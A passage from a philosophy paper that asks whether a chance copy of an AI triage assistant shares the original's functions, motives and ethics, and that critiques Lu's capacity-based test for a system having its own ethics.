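The copy has no etiological function at first, so on the etiological account it cannot malfunction. It would acquire a function if the hospital kept it because the nurses liked its lists. It has no maker, though we might say that the technician gave it a purpose. It has a role from its first shift, and by the standard of triage it makes the same errors as the original. If we judge motives by what a system is now disposed to do, the copy also has whatever motives the original has. Butlin's early account is an exception because it ties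 a system's goals to its own learning.

It seems right that the copy and the original should have the same reasons. Semler considers a similar case, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on well with people, and asks whether learning that it came from biological parents, a laboratory or a powerful magician should change our view of it as a moral agent. She looks for the relevant capacities, and Lu likewise emphasizes capacities over processes.

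Lu's test gives an odd result here, however. He credits a system with its own ethics when its capacities explain its moral conduct better than imposed rules or training do. Suppose we could explain a more sophisticated assistant's conduct equally well by its training or by its capacity for moral reasoning. It might then fail the test, while a copy of it that arose by chance might pass because it was never trained. A system surely can't gain its own ethics just by lacking a past, and Lu could avoid this result by asking only what the system is able to do now.
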